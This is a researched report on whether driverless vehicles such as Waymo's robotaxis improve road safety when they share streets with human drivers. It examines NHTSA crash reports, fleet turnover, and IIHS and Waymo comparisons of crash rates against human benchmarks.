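# Do automated agents keep their safety benefits while they share a system with people? Evidence from mixed traffic

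## What does it mean for safe machines to share a system with people?

Mixed traffic is traffic in which automated vehicles and human drivers use the same roads. In this report, an automated vehicle is one that does all the driving itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and a human driver is a person driving a vehicle that cannot do this. The usual argument for automated vehicles is that they crash less often than people do. Even if that is true, the roads may not become safer to the same degree, because people will follow these vehicles, cut in front of them, cross their paths and form opinions about them.

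A minor crash in Los Angeles in November 2025 illustrates the difference. At 4:20 a.m., a driverless Jaguar belonging to Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, entered an intersection on a yellow light as a bus finished a left turn in front of it. A cyclist then came out from behind the bus, riding against a red light. The Jaguar stopped inside the intersection to let the cyclist pass, and the car behind ran into it. Nobody reported an injury, but the Jaguar was towed. Waymo's account of the crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) appears in the agency's *Report 30270-13079* (2025). The account does not settle who was at fault.

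Waymo has described similar crashes elsewhere. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-9931* (2025), a driverless car in San Francisco stops mid-turn for a pedestrian outside the crosswalk, and the car turning behind it keeps going. Neither report shows how often such crashes happen.

### The agent and the system

The Jaguar in Los Angeles did well to stop for a cyclist who had no right of way, and the cyclist rode on. But another car hit the Jaguar from behind, and both cars were damaged. A human driver may not have done better. A slower one might have hit the cyclist, which would have been far worse, and an equally alert one might have stopped in the same spot and also been hit from behind.

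Agent safety is the harm an agent causes for a given amount of activity (usually a mile of driving), compared with the harm the person it replaces would have caused. System safety is the total harm to everyone on the road, compared with what would have happened if the agents had never arrived. If the following driver was to blame for the Los Angeles crash, it does not count against the Jaguar's agent safety, but it still counts in full towards the system's total harm. Any injury the cyclist escaped reduces that total.

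Some of that harm falls on people who never touch an automated vehicle. In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in its lane, signalling left, while it waited to move into the turning lane. A passenger car and then an SUV stopped behind it, and a second SUV hit the first. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13056* (2025), Waymo received notice on 3 November of an allegation that its car had contributed to the collision. If the allegation is right, the crash was a spillover, meaning an effect of automated agents on the safety of people who do not use them. Spillovers can also be good, as they may have been for the Los Angeles cyclist. Both kinds are hard to count when nobody touches the automated vehicle, because a crash two cars back may never reach the operator's records unless someone complains.

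British law treats the two kinds of safety as separate goals. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to write safety principles aimed at making authorised automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making road safety in Great Britain better than it would have been without these vehicles. The section did not come into force at Royal Assent, and in June 2026 ministers were still consulting on draft principles.

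In that consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government argues that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the vehicles will collectively meet that standard, and "this will result in an overall improvement in road safety". This may well be right, since a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, and the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or impatient. But the vehicles' good behaviour does not by itself show that a road they share with other people will be safer. The government accepts in the consultation that automated vehicles may bring different risks, especially in mixed traffic, and reports that one respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around a vehicle that seemed too cautious. Fleet data will not resolve the question soon, because ministers expect British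 fleets to be too small, in the short to medium term, to show statistically whether they have met a numerical safety standard.

The same gap can appear wherever a well-behaved machine joins a population of people. An aligned agent is an AI system that reliably does what its designers and users intend, which here includes avoiding harm to others. A good automated vehicle is a narrow example, though even a reliable one is not infallible. In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Replacing a person with a safer agent could still improve the safety of the whole system less than hoped, so the question of system safety is worth asking even about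 such an agent.

### Headway, time to collision and conflict

Much of what follows concerns one car behind another, which is a delicate arrangement. Headway is the time, in seconds, between a vehicle and the one it follows. If two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) with a headway of one second, the gap between them is 15 metres.

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If two cars are 15 metres apart and both travel at 15 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and they will not collide, and this would be true at any gap. If the front car then brakes, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, and the driver behind has not yet reacted, after one second the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is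 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. Half a second later, it is about 0.9 seconds.

If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the second one stops in time only if its driver's reaction time is no longer than the headway. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and follows one second behind will hit the car in front. The front car's designers control neither the reaction time nor the headway, but they can decide how early and how hard their car brakes. Braking gently may give the following driver more room but leave less for the cyclist.

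Most such moments end without contact, but researchers still count them. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) distributes software that searches simulated vehicle paths for conflicts. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. In practice, an analyst picks a threshold for time to collision and counts every case that falls below it. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the two cars above would have produced a conflict even if the second driver had swerved clear.

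Researchers count near misses, or conflicts, because crashes are rare and partly random, so a dangerous junction can take years to show up in crash records. Conflicts accumulate much faster, but they are only a loose proxy for crashes. In its manual for the same software, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, FHWA claims only that conflicts correlate with past crashes "to some degree". A 50% fall in simulated conflicts therefore doesn't imply that injuries would also fall by 50%.

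### Which vehicles count as automated

Many cars on sale today steer and brake for themselves some of the time, but they differ from robotaxis. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard scale, which has six levels based on how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue |
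|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Shared | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when needed |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

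The level describes the roles that the designers gave to the person and the system, and it does not change if the person fails to perform theirs. Someone who stops watching the road in a Level 1 car is still its driver. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards the level because it acts only briefly, so a Level 0 car may have it. In this report, "automated vehicle" means a Level 4 vehicle unless the text says otherwise, and the Los Angeles Jaguar was a Level 4 vehicle.

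Partly automated cars need to be considered separately, mainly because a Level 2 crash results from the actions of both the system and the person who was supposed to be supervising it. In *Framework for assessing the impacts of automated driving*, Innamaa, Smith and colleagues (2018) suggest that drivers may treat a Level 2 system as though it were Level 4. A crash that happens this way provides little evidence of how a Level 4 vehicle would have behaved.

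The American crash data for the two groups are not comparable either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash if automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash meets other conditions, which differ by level. For Levels 3 to 5, a tow or a certain amount of property damage is enough. For Level 2, somebody must have died or gone to hospital, an air bag must have opened, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian must have been struck. The Los Angeles crash met none of the Level 2 conditions, so the same crash involving a Level 2 car would not appear in the data. Many Level 2 cars also belong to private owners and record little, and their makers may never hear about a crash. Comparing the two totals therefore makes the driverless cars look worse than they are.

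The human drivers in these comparisons are also getting more help from their cars each year. Innamaa and colleagues point out that the ordinary traffic with which researchers compare automated vehicles already contains Level 1 and Level 2 cars. A benefit measured against the drivers of 2018 may therefore shrink when measured against those of 2026.

### How adding safe agents changes the total harm

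Evaluators of road technology have long listed the ways a new device can make travel safer or more dangerous. Kulmala, in *Ex-ante assessment of the safety effects of intelligent transport systems*, proposed nine, covering how much people travel, how likely they are to crash, how severe the crashes are, and how behaviour changes. The Trilateral Impact Assessment Sub-Group (2018), which developed a common framework for Europe, the United States and Japan, adapted the nine to automated vehicles. Three matter most when only some vehicles are automated: automated vehicles replace riskier drivers, they interact with the remaining people in new ways, and those people change their behaviour.

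Replacement is the effect most people have in mind when they call automated vehicles safe. Its size depends on which driver the vehicle replaces. A robotaxi removes a lot of risk when it replaces a drunk driver, but much less when it replaces a sober, careful taxi driver. If the passenger would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, the robotaxi replaces no driver and adds miles to the road. The Sub-Group lists the amount of travel as a separate mechanism because harm per mile can fall while the number of miles grows.

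New encounters change the total even if no human driver changes their habits. Suppose the driver behind the Jaguar has followed every car at the same short distance for twenty years. Only the vehicle in front is new, and it may stop when most human drivers would have rolled on. If average behaviour changes only because people meet a different mix of vehicles, the change is called a composition effect, and it can easily be mistaken for a change in the people themselves.

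How often such encounters occur depends on the automated share, the percentage of vehicles (or of miles, where stated) that are automated. Papers often call this the penetration rate. At a share of 10 per cent, if vehicles mix at random, a human driver follows an automated vehicle in 9 per cent of all pairs, and an automated vehicle follows a human driver in another 9 per cent. Only 1 per cent of pairs consist of two automated vehicles. At low shares, then, automated vehicles do nearly all their driving next to people. Some of these encounters should be safer than the ones between human drivers that they replace, since an automated vehicle that keeps its distance is less likely to run into the person ahead. Others may be less safe. Drivers settle who goes first by flashing their headlights or slowing a little, and the Sub-Group expects that exchange to change when one party is a machine.

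Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act because automated agents are present. The Sub-Group gives the example of imitation, in which human drivers pick up the driving style of the automated vehicles around them. Imitation would help if that style is calm, but it would do harm if the vehicles follow each other very closely and rely on reactions faster than people's. Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024) suggest in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles’ Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios* that people may also overestimate how well the vehicles avoid accidents and take more risks around them. The Sub-Group also mentions "teasing", where somebody jumps in front of an automated vehicle for fun, to make it stop. It classes teasing as interaction, but teasing fits better under adaptation because the person is using something they have learned about the machine.

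A composition effect lasts only as long as the encounter with the automated vehicle, but a habit can carry over to encounters with other road users. A pedestrian who learns that robotaxis always stop may step out in front of a human driver who does not, and a driver who has learned patience behind a robotaxi may stay patient on a street without any. The two effects also call for different evidence. Researchers can study composition by varying the mix of vehicles in a simulation, but they have to observe real people to study adaptation. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that the simple rules popular simulators use for human drivers poorly reproduce how much real drivers vary and adapt. A formula later in this report combines the three effects into one figure for a whole road.

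### Why traffic, and what it leaves out

Road traffic is the best-measured case of machines working among people who did not choose them. The harm is physical and fairly easy to count, and researchers have studied traffic conflicts since the late 1960s, so the methods predate automated vehicles. In the United States, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. In 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, asked in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* for approval to collect reports for three more years. Automated vehicles also tend to record a lot of data from many sensors, so a crash that would once have left two conflicting accounts now often leaves a detailed log.

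The records have gaps that matter especially for system safety. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so its data give crash counts but not crash rates. The companies also write the crash narratives themselves. So far, the records cover only traffic in which automated vehicles are a small minority. Joe-Wong and colleagues also warn that findings from one road network may not hold on another with a different layout.

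Findings from traffic also don't apply to every kind of AI system. An encounter on the road lasts seconds, under rules that both sides mostly know. A person who drives aggressively around a robotaxi risks damaging their own car, whereas someone dealing with a software agent may face no such risk and may not even know that it is a machine.

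## How long will the mixed period on the roads last?

The automated share of private cars can only rise slowly. Even if every new car sold in the United States from tomorrow were automated, people would still be driving a sizeable minority of the country's vehicles in the early 2040s. Robotaxis could change the mix sooner on some streets, because each one can cover far more miles than a private car, but so far they account for a tiny fraction of American driving.

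### How quickly Americans replace their cars

Fleet turnover is the replacement of old vehicles by new ones through sales and scrapping. The data firm S&P Global Mobility counted 289 million light vehicles (cars, SUVs, pickups and vans) on American roads (*U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025*, 2025). Owners were scrapping 4.5% of the fleet a year, or about 13 million vehicles, and they registered just over 16 million new ones in 2024. The difference matches the fleet's growth of about 3 million.

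The average age of 12.8 years was a record at the time. Kirchner (2026) reported in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* that by December 2026 a Toyota executive was telling journalists the average had reached 13. The Auto Care Association, a trade body for the parts and repair business, puts it at 12.9, according to Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years*. The long-term rise matters more here than this small difference. The average passenger car was 8.9 years old in 2000 and 14.5 in 2025, according to federal figures cited by Littlechild (2026) in *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*. Light trucks, which include most SUVs, went from 8.4 to 11.9.

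Fleets elsewhere differ in age. The average European vehicle should pass 14 years in 2026 and reach 16 by 2034, according to S&P Global Mobility's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026), while the average Chinese car is under seven, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026). But a growing fleet can have a low average age even if old cars are replaced slowly, because buyers keep adding new ones, and S&P expects the number of vehicles in Greater China to grow by 2.2% a year until 2034.

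### If every new vehicle were automated from today

A simple estimate treats the fleet as a stock, with sales flowing in and scrapped vehicles flowing out. Suppose that every vehicle sold from today is automated, and that owners scrap 4.5% of the remaining human-driven vehicles each year. After one year, 95.5% of the original 289 million are left, or 276 million. After two years, 95.5% of those are left, or 264 million. After *t* years the number is

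human-driven vehicles = 289 million × 0.955^*t*

The number of human-driven vehicles falls to half after about 15 years and to a tenth after about 50. Their share of the fleet falls somewhat faster because the total fleet keeps growing. The last column below is based on assumed growth of 3 million vehicles a year.

| Years from the start | Human-driven vehicles left | Share of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
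| 0 | 289 million | 100% |
| 5 | 230 million | 76% |
| 10 | 182 million | 57% |
| 15 | 145 million | 43% |
| 25 | 91 million | 25% |
| 50 | 29 million | 7% |

The later rows are too pessimistic because the scrappage rate isn't constant in reality. A two-year-old car is less likely to be scrapped this year than a thirty-year-old one. If a fleet lost 4.5% of its cars of every age each year, its average age would settle at roughly 18 to 22 years, depending on how fast the fleet was growing. The real average is about 13, so owners must be scrapping the oldest vehicles much faster than 4.5% a year and the newest ones more slowly.

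If every vehicle instead lasted exactly 18 years, sales of 16 million a year would replace the whole fleet in that time, and the average age would be about nine years. The real fleet lies between these two extremes.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, gives a better idea of how quickly the last vehicles without a safety feature leave the road. US rules have required it on new light vehicles since September 2011, so nearly all the vehicles that lack it are old. In 2023 it was unavailable on 20% of registered vehicles, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute expects that share to drop to 5% by 2034, a relative decline of about 12% a year.

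Combining the two rates gives a rough but more realistic timetable. In the simple model, the human-driven share falls to half after about 12 years, and by then every human-driven vehicle is at least 12 years old. If the share then falls by 12% a year, it drops to a tenth after about 25 years and a twentieth after about 30.

That timetable assumes that carmakers switch overnight, which they will not do. Suppose instead that the automated share of new sales climbs evenly from zero to 100% over 20 years. After ten years, half of all new vehicles are automated, but dealers have sold only about 40 million automated vehicles in total. Even if every one is still on the road, they make up about an eighth of the fleet. A 20-year ramp delays the point at which half the fleet is automated by more than a decade.

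Electric cars are now at the start of such a ramp. Americans registered more than a million of them in 2023, at least 6% of that year's new vehicles. In January 2024, electric vehicles still made up only 3.2 million of the fleet's 286 million vehicles, or about 1.1%, according to Automotive Fleet's *Average Age of Vehicles in the US Continues to Rise*.

### How long earlier safety features took

The Highway Loss Data Institute has been forecasting the spread of new features since 2012. It uses 30 years of registrations to calculate what share of vehicles survive from one year of age to the next, then applies those rates to the future fleet.

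| Feature | First model year | When it became general on new vehicles | On registered vehicles in 2023 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | September 2011, by law | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | May 2018, by law | 57% | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | September 2022, by voluntary agreement | 28% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | Not yet | 5% | After 2050 |

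Stability control, cameras and emergency braking each need 38 or 39 years to get from the first model to 95% of the fleet, even though the stability control figures slightly overstate its spread by including vehicles on which it was only an option. The wait is 22 or 23 years if counted from the date when nearly every new vehicle had to have the feature, or when carmakers had promised to fit it. Many cars already had these features by then, so a feature that went from no new cars to all of them at once would take longer than that, which fits the estimate of about 30 years.

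These forecasts have been fairly stable. In 2017 the institute expected emergency braking to reach 95% in 2045 and rear cameras to do so in 2039, as Automotive Fleet reported in *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2017). Seven years later, after the pandemic had cut new registrations by 22% in 2020, the date for emergency braking was still 2045 and the date for rear cameras had moved to 2040. This suggests that a bad year or two for car sales makes little difference, though the target dates are still too far off to show whether the forecasts are right.

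A lasting change in scrapping would matter more. Scrappage rates from 2015 to 2025 averaged about a fifth lower than in the previous 15 years, according to Lang Marketing figures in *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (aftermarket MATTERS, 2026). If owners scrapped 5.6% of vehicles a year instead of 4.5%, the number of human-driven vehicles in the simple model would halve in 12 years instead of 15. Safety features may also slow turnover a little. The Highway Loss Data Institute has found that cars with stability control stay on the road longer than cars without it. It left any extra lifespan from newer collision-avoidance features out of its forecasts because small changes in scrapping had little effect on the results.

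The mixed period may never end completely. The institute notes that no feature has yet reached every registered vehicle, and that some people keep old cars as collectables. It therefore forecasts only when a feature will reach 95% of registered vehicles. The remaining 5% would be more than 14 million vehicles in today's fleet.

### Forecasts for automation in private cars

The last row of the feature table, adaptive cruise control with lane centring, comes closest to a forecast for automated private cars. This Level 2 feature keeps a set distance from the car in front and steers within the lane, but a person still has to supervise it. In its 2025 update, the institute predicts that 24% of registered vehicles will have the feature by 2029, according to the National Safety Council, a US safety charity.

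Moore (2025), the chief insurance operations officer of the institute's parent group, states in *ADAS and Automated Driving* that car insurers pay for the institute's work. Insurers gain from fewer claims, so they have a reason to promote safety features, but they have no obvious reason to prefer a late date over an early one. The method is also public, and the registration data come from S&P.

Naumann and colleagues (2023) modelled the spread of driver assistance up to 2050 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. According to the National Safety Council's summary, the technology would prevent about 249,000 deaths over 30 years in their most likely scenario, while the number of people killed each year would stay roughly level. Any single forecast is uncertain, since the estimates range from about 152,000 deaths prevented in the pessimistic scenario to 298,000 in the optimistic one.

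Autosphere reports that the Auto Care Association expects the American fleet to exceed 301 million vehicles within three years. The association's members sell parts and repairs for older cars, so they have an interest in people keeping them. But the forecast is close to what S&P's growth of 3 million a year would produce. A fleet still growing in 2029 would give little sign that Americans were giving up their own cars for robotaxis.

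### Why robotaxis can spread faster

The slow replacement of household cars does not limit a robotaxi company in the same way, because a passenger can ride in a new automated vehicle while still owning a 13-year-old sedan. These rides change the automated share of miles, and encounters on the road depend on miles driven.

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, based on the federal estimate of 36,640 road deaths at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). That averages about 11,500 miles for each of 289 million light vehicles, a slight overestimate because the total includes heavy lorries and buses. A robotaxi that ran 12 hours a day at an average of 15 miles per hour would cover about 66,000 miles a year, nearly six times the light-vehicle average.

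In March 2026, Waymo (2026) said that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel and had driven over 170 million such miles in total. At that pace, they would drive another 170 million in about ten months. Four million miles a week is about 208 million a year, as much as 18,000 average private vehicles drive. About 3,200 robotaxis on the schedule above could cover the same distance.

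Waymo's 208 million miles are about 0.006% of all American driving, or one mile in 16,000. The share is much higher where the cars run, but probably still small. If all of Waymo's driving took place in areas with a twentieth of the country's traffic, its share there would be about one mile in 800.

To drive a tenth of all American miles, robotaxis would have to cover about 1,600 times as many miles as Waymo's did in March. That is nearly eleven doublings, so even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would take until late 2036. But it would take only about 5 million robotaxis, less than 2% of the fleet, if each drove 66,000 miles a year. Carmakers could build that many in under four months at the annual sales pace of 16.3 million that JD Power forecast in *May SAAR to Reach 16.3 million as Retail Sales Rise 6.0%* (2026). It would take about 29 million automated private cars, each driven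 as much as the average car is now, to cover the same share of miles.

The comparison overstates how much human driving each robotaxi would replace, for two reasons. Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty between passengers, which adds to traffic without replacing a human driver. And one robotaxi cannot do the work of six private cars at eight in the morning, when all six owners want to leave for work. A company that bought enough robotaxis for the morning rush would have many of them idle by eleven, so its average mileage per vehicle would fall.

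Robotaxis also need enough customers close together, so the mixed period is likely to differ from place to place. Robotaxis could make up a substantial share of traffic in a city centre while people still drive almost all private cars. Rural areas have fewer passengers to share a vehicle, and some of the most rural states also have the oldest cars. S&P Global Mobility found that Montana's vehicles are the oldest in the country, with an average age more than five years above the national figure. Drivers there may be among the last Americans to share the road with many automated vehicles and to stop driving themselves.

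## What do crash records show about driverless cars among human drivers?

Robotaxis account for a tiny fraction of American driving, but Waymo's have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers do. The difference is smaller and less certain for crashes in which another driver hits the robotaxi from behind. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo's cars, and it leaves out crashes between other vehicles.

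### How IIHS made the crash records comparable

The most thorough outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that operators of Level 4 vehicles had sent to NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable narrative. This left 736.

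The researchers still had to decide which of the 736 to count. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that most drivers would never mention. A human driver's crash enters police records only if somebody reports it, and more than half of American crashes go unreported. So the researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes, maybe or no. They always answered yes if an airbag had opened, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene.

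They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the sample. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those the Waymo car had no human driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin during the study. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways, and police recorded 901,525 crash involvements for these human drivers. An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo's cars had 1.28 involvements per million miles, 68% fewer than the human rate of 4.06. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, which allows for chance in the crash counts, is 60% to 75%.

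Much depends on how the researchers read the narratives. They judged 64 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample to be reportable. At the human rate there would have been about 203, so Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the other 308. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, far above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because the human rate includes only crashes that reached the police.

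The dismissed crashes seem unlikely to account for Waymo's lower crash rate. Across all operators, the federal data mention police involvement in 16% of them. Adding back 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes would still leave its rate about 44% lower than the human one. The estimate could also understate the reduction, since 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes were only "maybe". Without them, the reduction would be 88%.

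Waymo supplied the mileage itself, and an outsider cannot easily check it, but the two rates would match only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. The federal estimates of human mileage also have problems. Between 2023 and 2024, the Phoenix estimate fell by nearly a fifth and the San Francisco estimate rose by more than a quarter, possibly because of a data error. Teoh and colleagues report that this did not substantively change their conclusions.

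### Why the results differ between cities

| City | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
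| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means very little because the number of crashes is so small. Waymo's cars had two, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate.

Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes and a 67% reduction, almost the same as before. Without this weighting, adding the cities together could mislead, because more than half of Waymo's driving, but a smaller share of human driving, was in Phoenix.

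The crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is about half that in Phoenix, which may have more to do with police records than with driving. Injury crashes occur at nearly the same rate in both areas, 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. But they make up 53% of recorded crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's records probably miss more minor crashes. Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, while California requires it only above $1,000.

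The two cities look much more alike for injury crashes alone, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix. These figures are rough because they are based on five Waymo crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix.

In the San Francisco comparison, Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, while the human figures also include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, so the 35% probably understates how much better Waymo's cars did than people driving on the same streets.

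### Hitting other cars and being hit

Each rear-end crash between two human drivers involves one striking vehicle, behind, and one struck vehicle, in front, so the human rates of striking and being struck are identical. The two rates were very different for Waymo's driverless cars.

| Role in a two-vehicle rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
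| Striking | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Waymo's cars almost certainly hit the car in front less often than human drivers did. They may also have been hit from behind less often. The best estimate is a rate 40% lower, but the interval for the rate ratio just includes 1 (the same rate as human drivers), so the difference could be due to chance.

These rates are useful because crash shares alone can mislead. In early California reports on automated test cars, most crashes involved another vehicle rear-ending the test car. This does not show that other drivers hit these cars unusually often, because a car that causes almost no crashes will have a high share of such collisions even if other drivers hit it no more often than they hit anyone else.

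Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result without using mileage, and so could include every operator. The method compares how often automated vehicles struck another vehicle with how often they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), or roughly one crash in which the vehicle struck another for every eight in which it was struck. Without the dominant operator the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0.00 to 0.45. Other companies' vehicles may therefore show the same pattern, but there are too few crashes to be confident about its size.

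The ratio would also fall if automated vehicles braked so abruptly that people hit them more often. The IIHS rates are evidence against this explanation for Waymo, whose striking rate fell by 91% while its struck rate did not rise. However, both studies draw on the same federal reports, so they would share any errors in them.

Jang found one such problem when a language model used the companies' narratives to decide which vehicle had struck the other. Separately coded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. It seems to have followed the companies' account. IIHS's researchers also used narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other, and may have been misled in the same way, though less often. Jang's ratio uses the contact points instead, but the companies supply those too.

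Teoh and colleagues also judged which vehicle contributed most to each crash, and named Waymo's car as the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. Other people's driving therefore seems to account for most of the crashes that remain. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026) searched the federal reports for unusual crashes and found that odd behaviour by the other party was more common in them.

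### Which injury crashes remain

Waymo's own published comparison covers more than five times as many miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in the four cities and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

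| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share of expected crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
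| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| All other types | about 150 | about 50 | about −67% | 15% | 27% |

Front-to-rear crashes made up about half of the actual total, compared with about a sixth of the expected total, even though there were fewer of them than expected. At an intersection, a driverless car can often make up for another driver's mistake by approaching slowly, waiting when someone runs a red light, or braking before their paths cross. But when it is stopped at a light, it can do very little to avoid being hit from behind by a driver who is looking at a phone.

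Waymo does not say in how many of the 88 front-to-rear crashes its car struck another vehicle and in how many it was struck. If human drivers' front-to-rear crashes divide about evenly between the two roles, a car that never struck another vehicle but was struck as often as a human-driven one would have about half as many. The actual reduction was 48%, which suggests that other drivers injure people by running into the back of Waymo's cars about as often as they do with human-driven cars. IIHS's best estimate for being struck is more favourable, but its interval is also consistent with a similar rate. Neither source explains why. A later section considers whether people leave shorter gaps behind automated vehicles.

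The injuries that other drivers still cause in crashes with driverless cars seem to be mostly less severe. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes means about three crashes instead of 58. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference.

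### How much depends on the human benchmark

Waymo has an interest in these figures, so its choice of benchmark deserves attention. The method comes largely from its researchers' peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures to the types of vehicle, roads and places in which Waymo operated. Front-to-rear injury crashes were then only 28% below the human rate, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo robotaxis better than human drivers*, while intersection crashes were already down 96%.

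For San Francisco, Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

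The reduction is large with either benchmark, but its size depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own San Francisco benchmark, but would be only 64% below the adjusted IIHS one. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a robotaxi in a busy downtown should be compared with people driving in that downtown. But it depends on estimates of how far people drive in each small area, which are harder to get right than a regional total.

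Time of day seems less likely to have made Waymo look safer than it is. People crash more often late at night, and *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, adjusted the human benchmark to match when and where Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was still 82% lower than the adjusted benchmark, with an interval of 77% to 88%.

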